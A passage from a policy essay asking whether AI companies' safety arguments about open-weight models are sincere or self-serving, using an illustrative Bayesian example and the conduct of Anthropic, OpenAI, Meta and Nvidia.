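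Motive matters to the charge of capture because Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a company to have knowingly pushed regulation away from the public interest. A company that sincerely believed in a harmful rule would not meet that definition, although the public would be just as badly off. Legislators deciding how to vote therefore need to know a rule's effects more than its supporters' beliefs.

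But a company's interest affects how strongly its claims count as evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous, and someone then warns them about it. The figures below are invented to show how much the strength of that warning as evidence depends on who gives it.

| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Chance of danger after the warning |
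|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Competitor that profits from alarm | 90% | 80% | 22% |

Of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The tester warns about 18 of the dangerous ones and 8 of the safe ones, so 18 of its 26 warnings are correct. The competitor also warns about 18 dangerous models, but it warns about 64 safe ones as well, so only 18 of its 82 warnings are correct. Officials learn little from the competitor's warning because it would probably have warned them even if the model were safe. The same reasoning applies when an open-weight developer, or a company that sells chips to run its models, says a model is safe.

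Officials should therefore respond to a warning from a company that stands to gain from it by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company. They could ask for the full methods and results, including the tests that came out badly, because Wei's interviewees described companies withholding important information and publicising favourable examples. They could also have someone else repeat the work. British testers, for example, got a similar result with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made Anthropic's report on a Zhipu model's weak safeguards more credible.

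Independent experts need some scrutiny too. Carpenter warned in ProMarket that universities increasingly depend on money from companies and governments. Carpenter and Moss also note that activists may value a goal such as safety more highly than the public does. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make them, including Andreessen Horowitz.

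A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it. Amodei wrote that American businesses should remain free to use open-weight models, and acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition. NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July letter conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them. Each may have made the concession to seem reasonable, but their critics can cite it against them.

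### The case for sincerity and the case against

The best evidence that Anthropic's safety arguments are sincere is what the company has given up. In April it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, when it could have sold the model widely. It also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In June the government used a power much like the one Amodei had just requested to take Anthropic's best models offline. The company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, even though it had a good commercial reason to drop the subject.

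Sceptics can answer much of this. Withholding Mythos brought valuable publicity, and large customers could still get it. The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, but that principle concerned weapons and surveillance, not open weights. Two of the three measures that Amodei requested in July would fall mainly on other companies. Above all, when Anthropic wrote a bill, it chose terms that would have made it hard for the government to block Anthropic's models.

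The evidence that OpenAI's safety arguments are sincere comes mostly from what it has done. In August 2025 it released open-weight models that anyone could use instead of its paid ones. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and tested it. But OpenAI's changing position on licences is stronger evidence that its safety arguments are a cover for commercial aims.

Companies on the open side have made sacrifices too. Meta spent heavily on Llama and let most businesses use it for free. But Meta earns its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so it could afford this more easily than Anthropic could. Nvidia and Microsoft gave up less by signing a letter in favour of models that run on the chips and cloud services they sell.

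Safety arguments are a deliberate cover only if the companies making them don't believe them. Companies' public conduct doesn't establish that, but it does support the lesser charge that they choose the remedies that cost them least. People can do this in good faith, because an executive whose fortune depends on a closed model will believe its dangers are easier to manage than a competitor's, and an investor in open models will tend to make the opposite mistake. A company's public statements would look much the same whether or not its executives believed them. Internal messages, which Congress can subpoena, could show whether executives privately doubted the risks or benefits they described in public.
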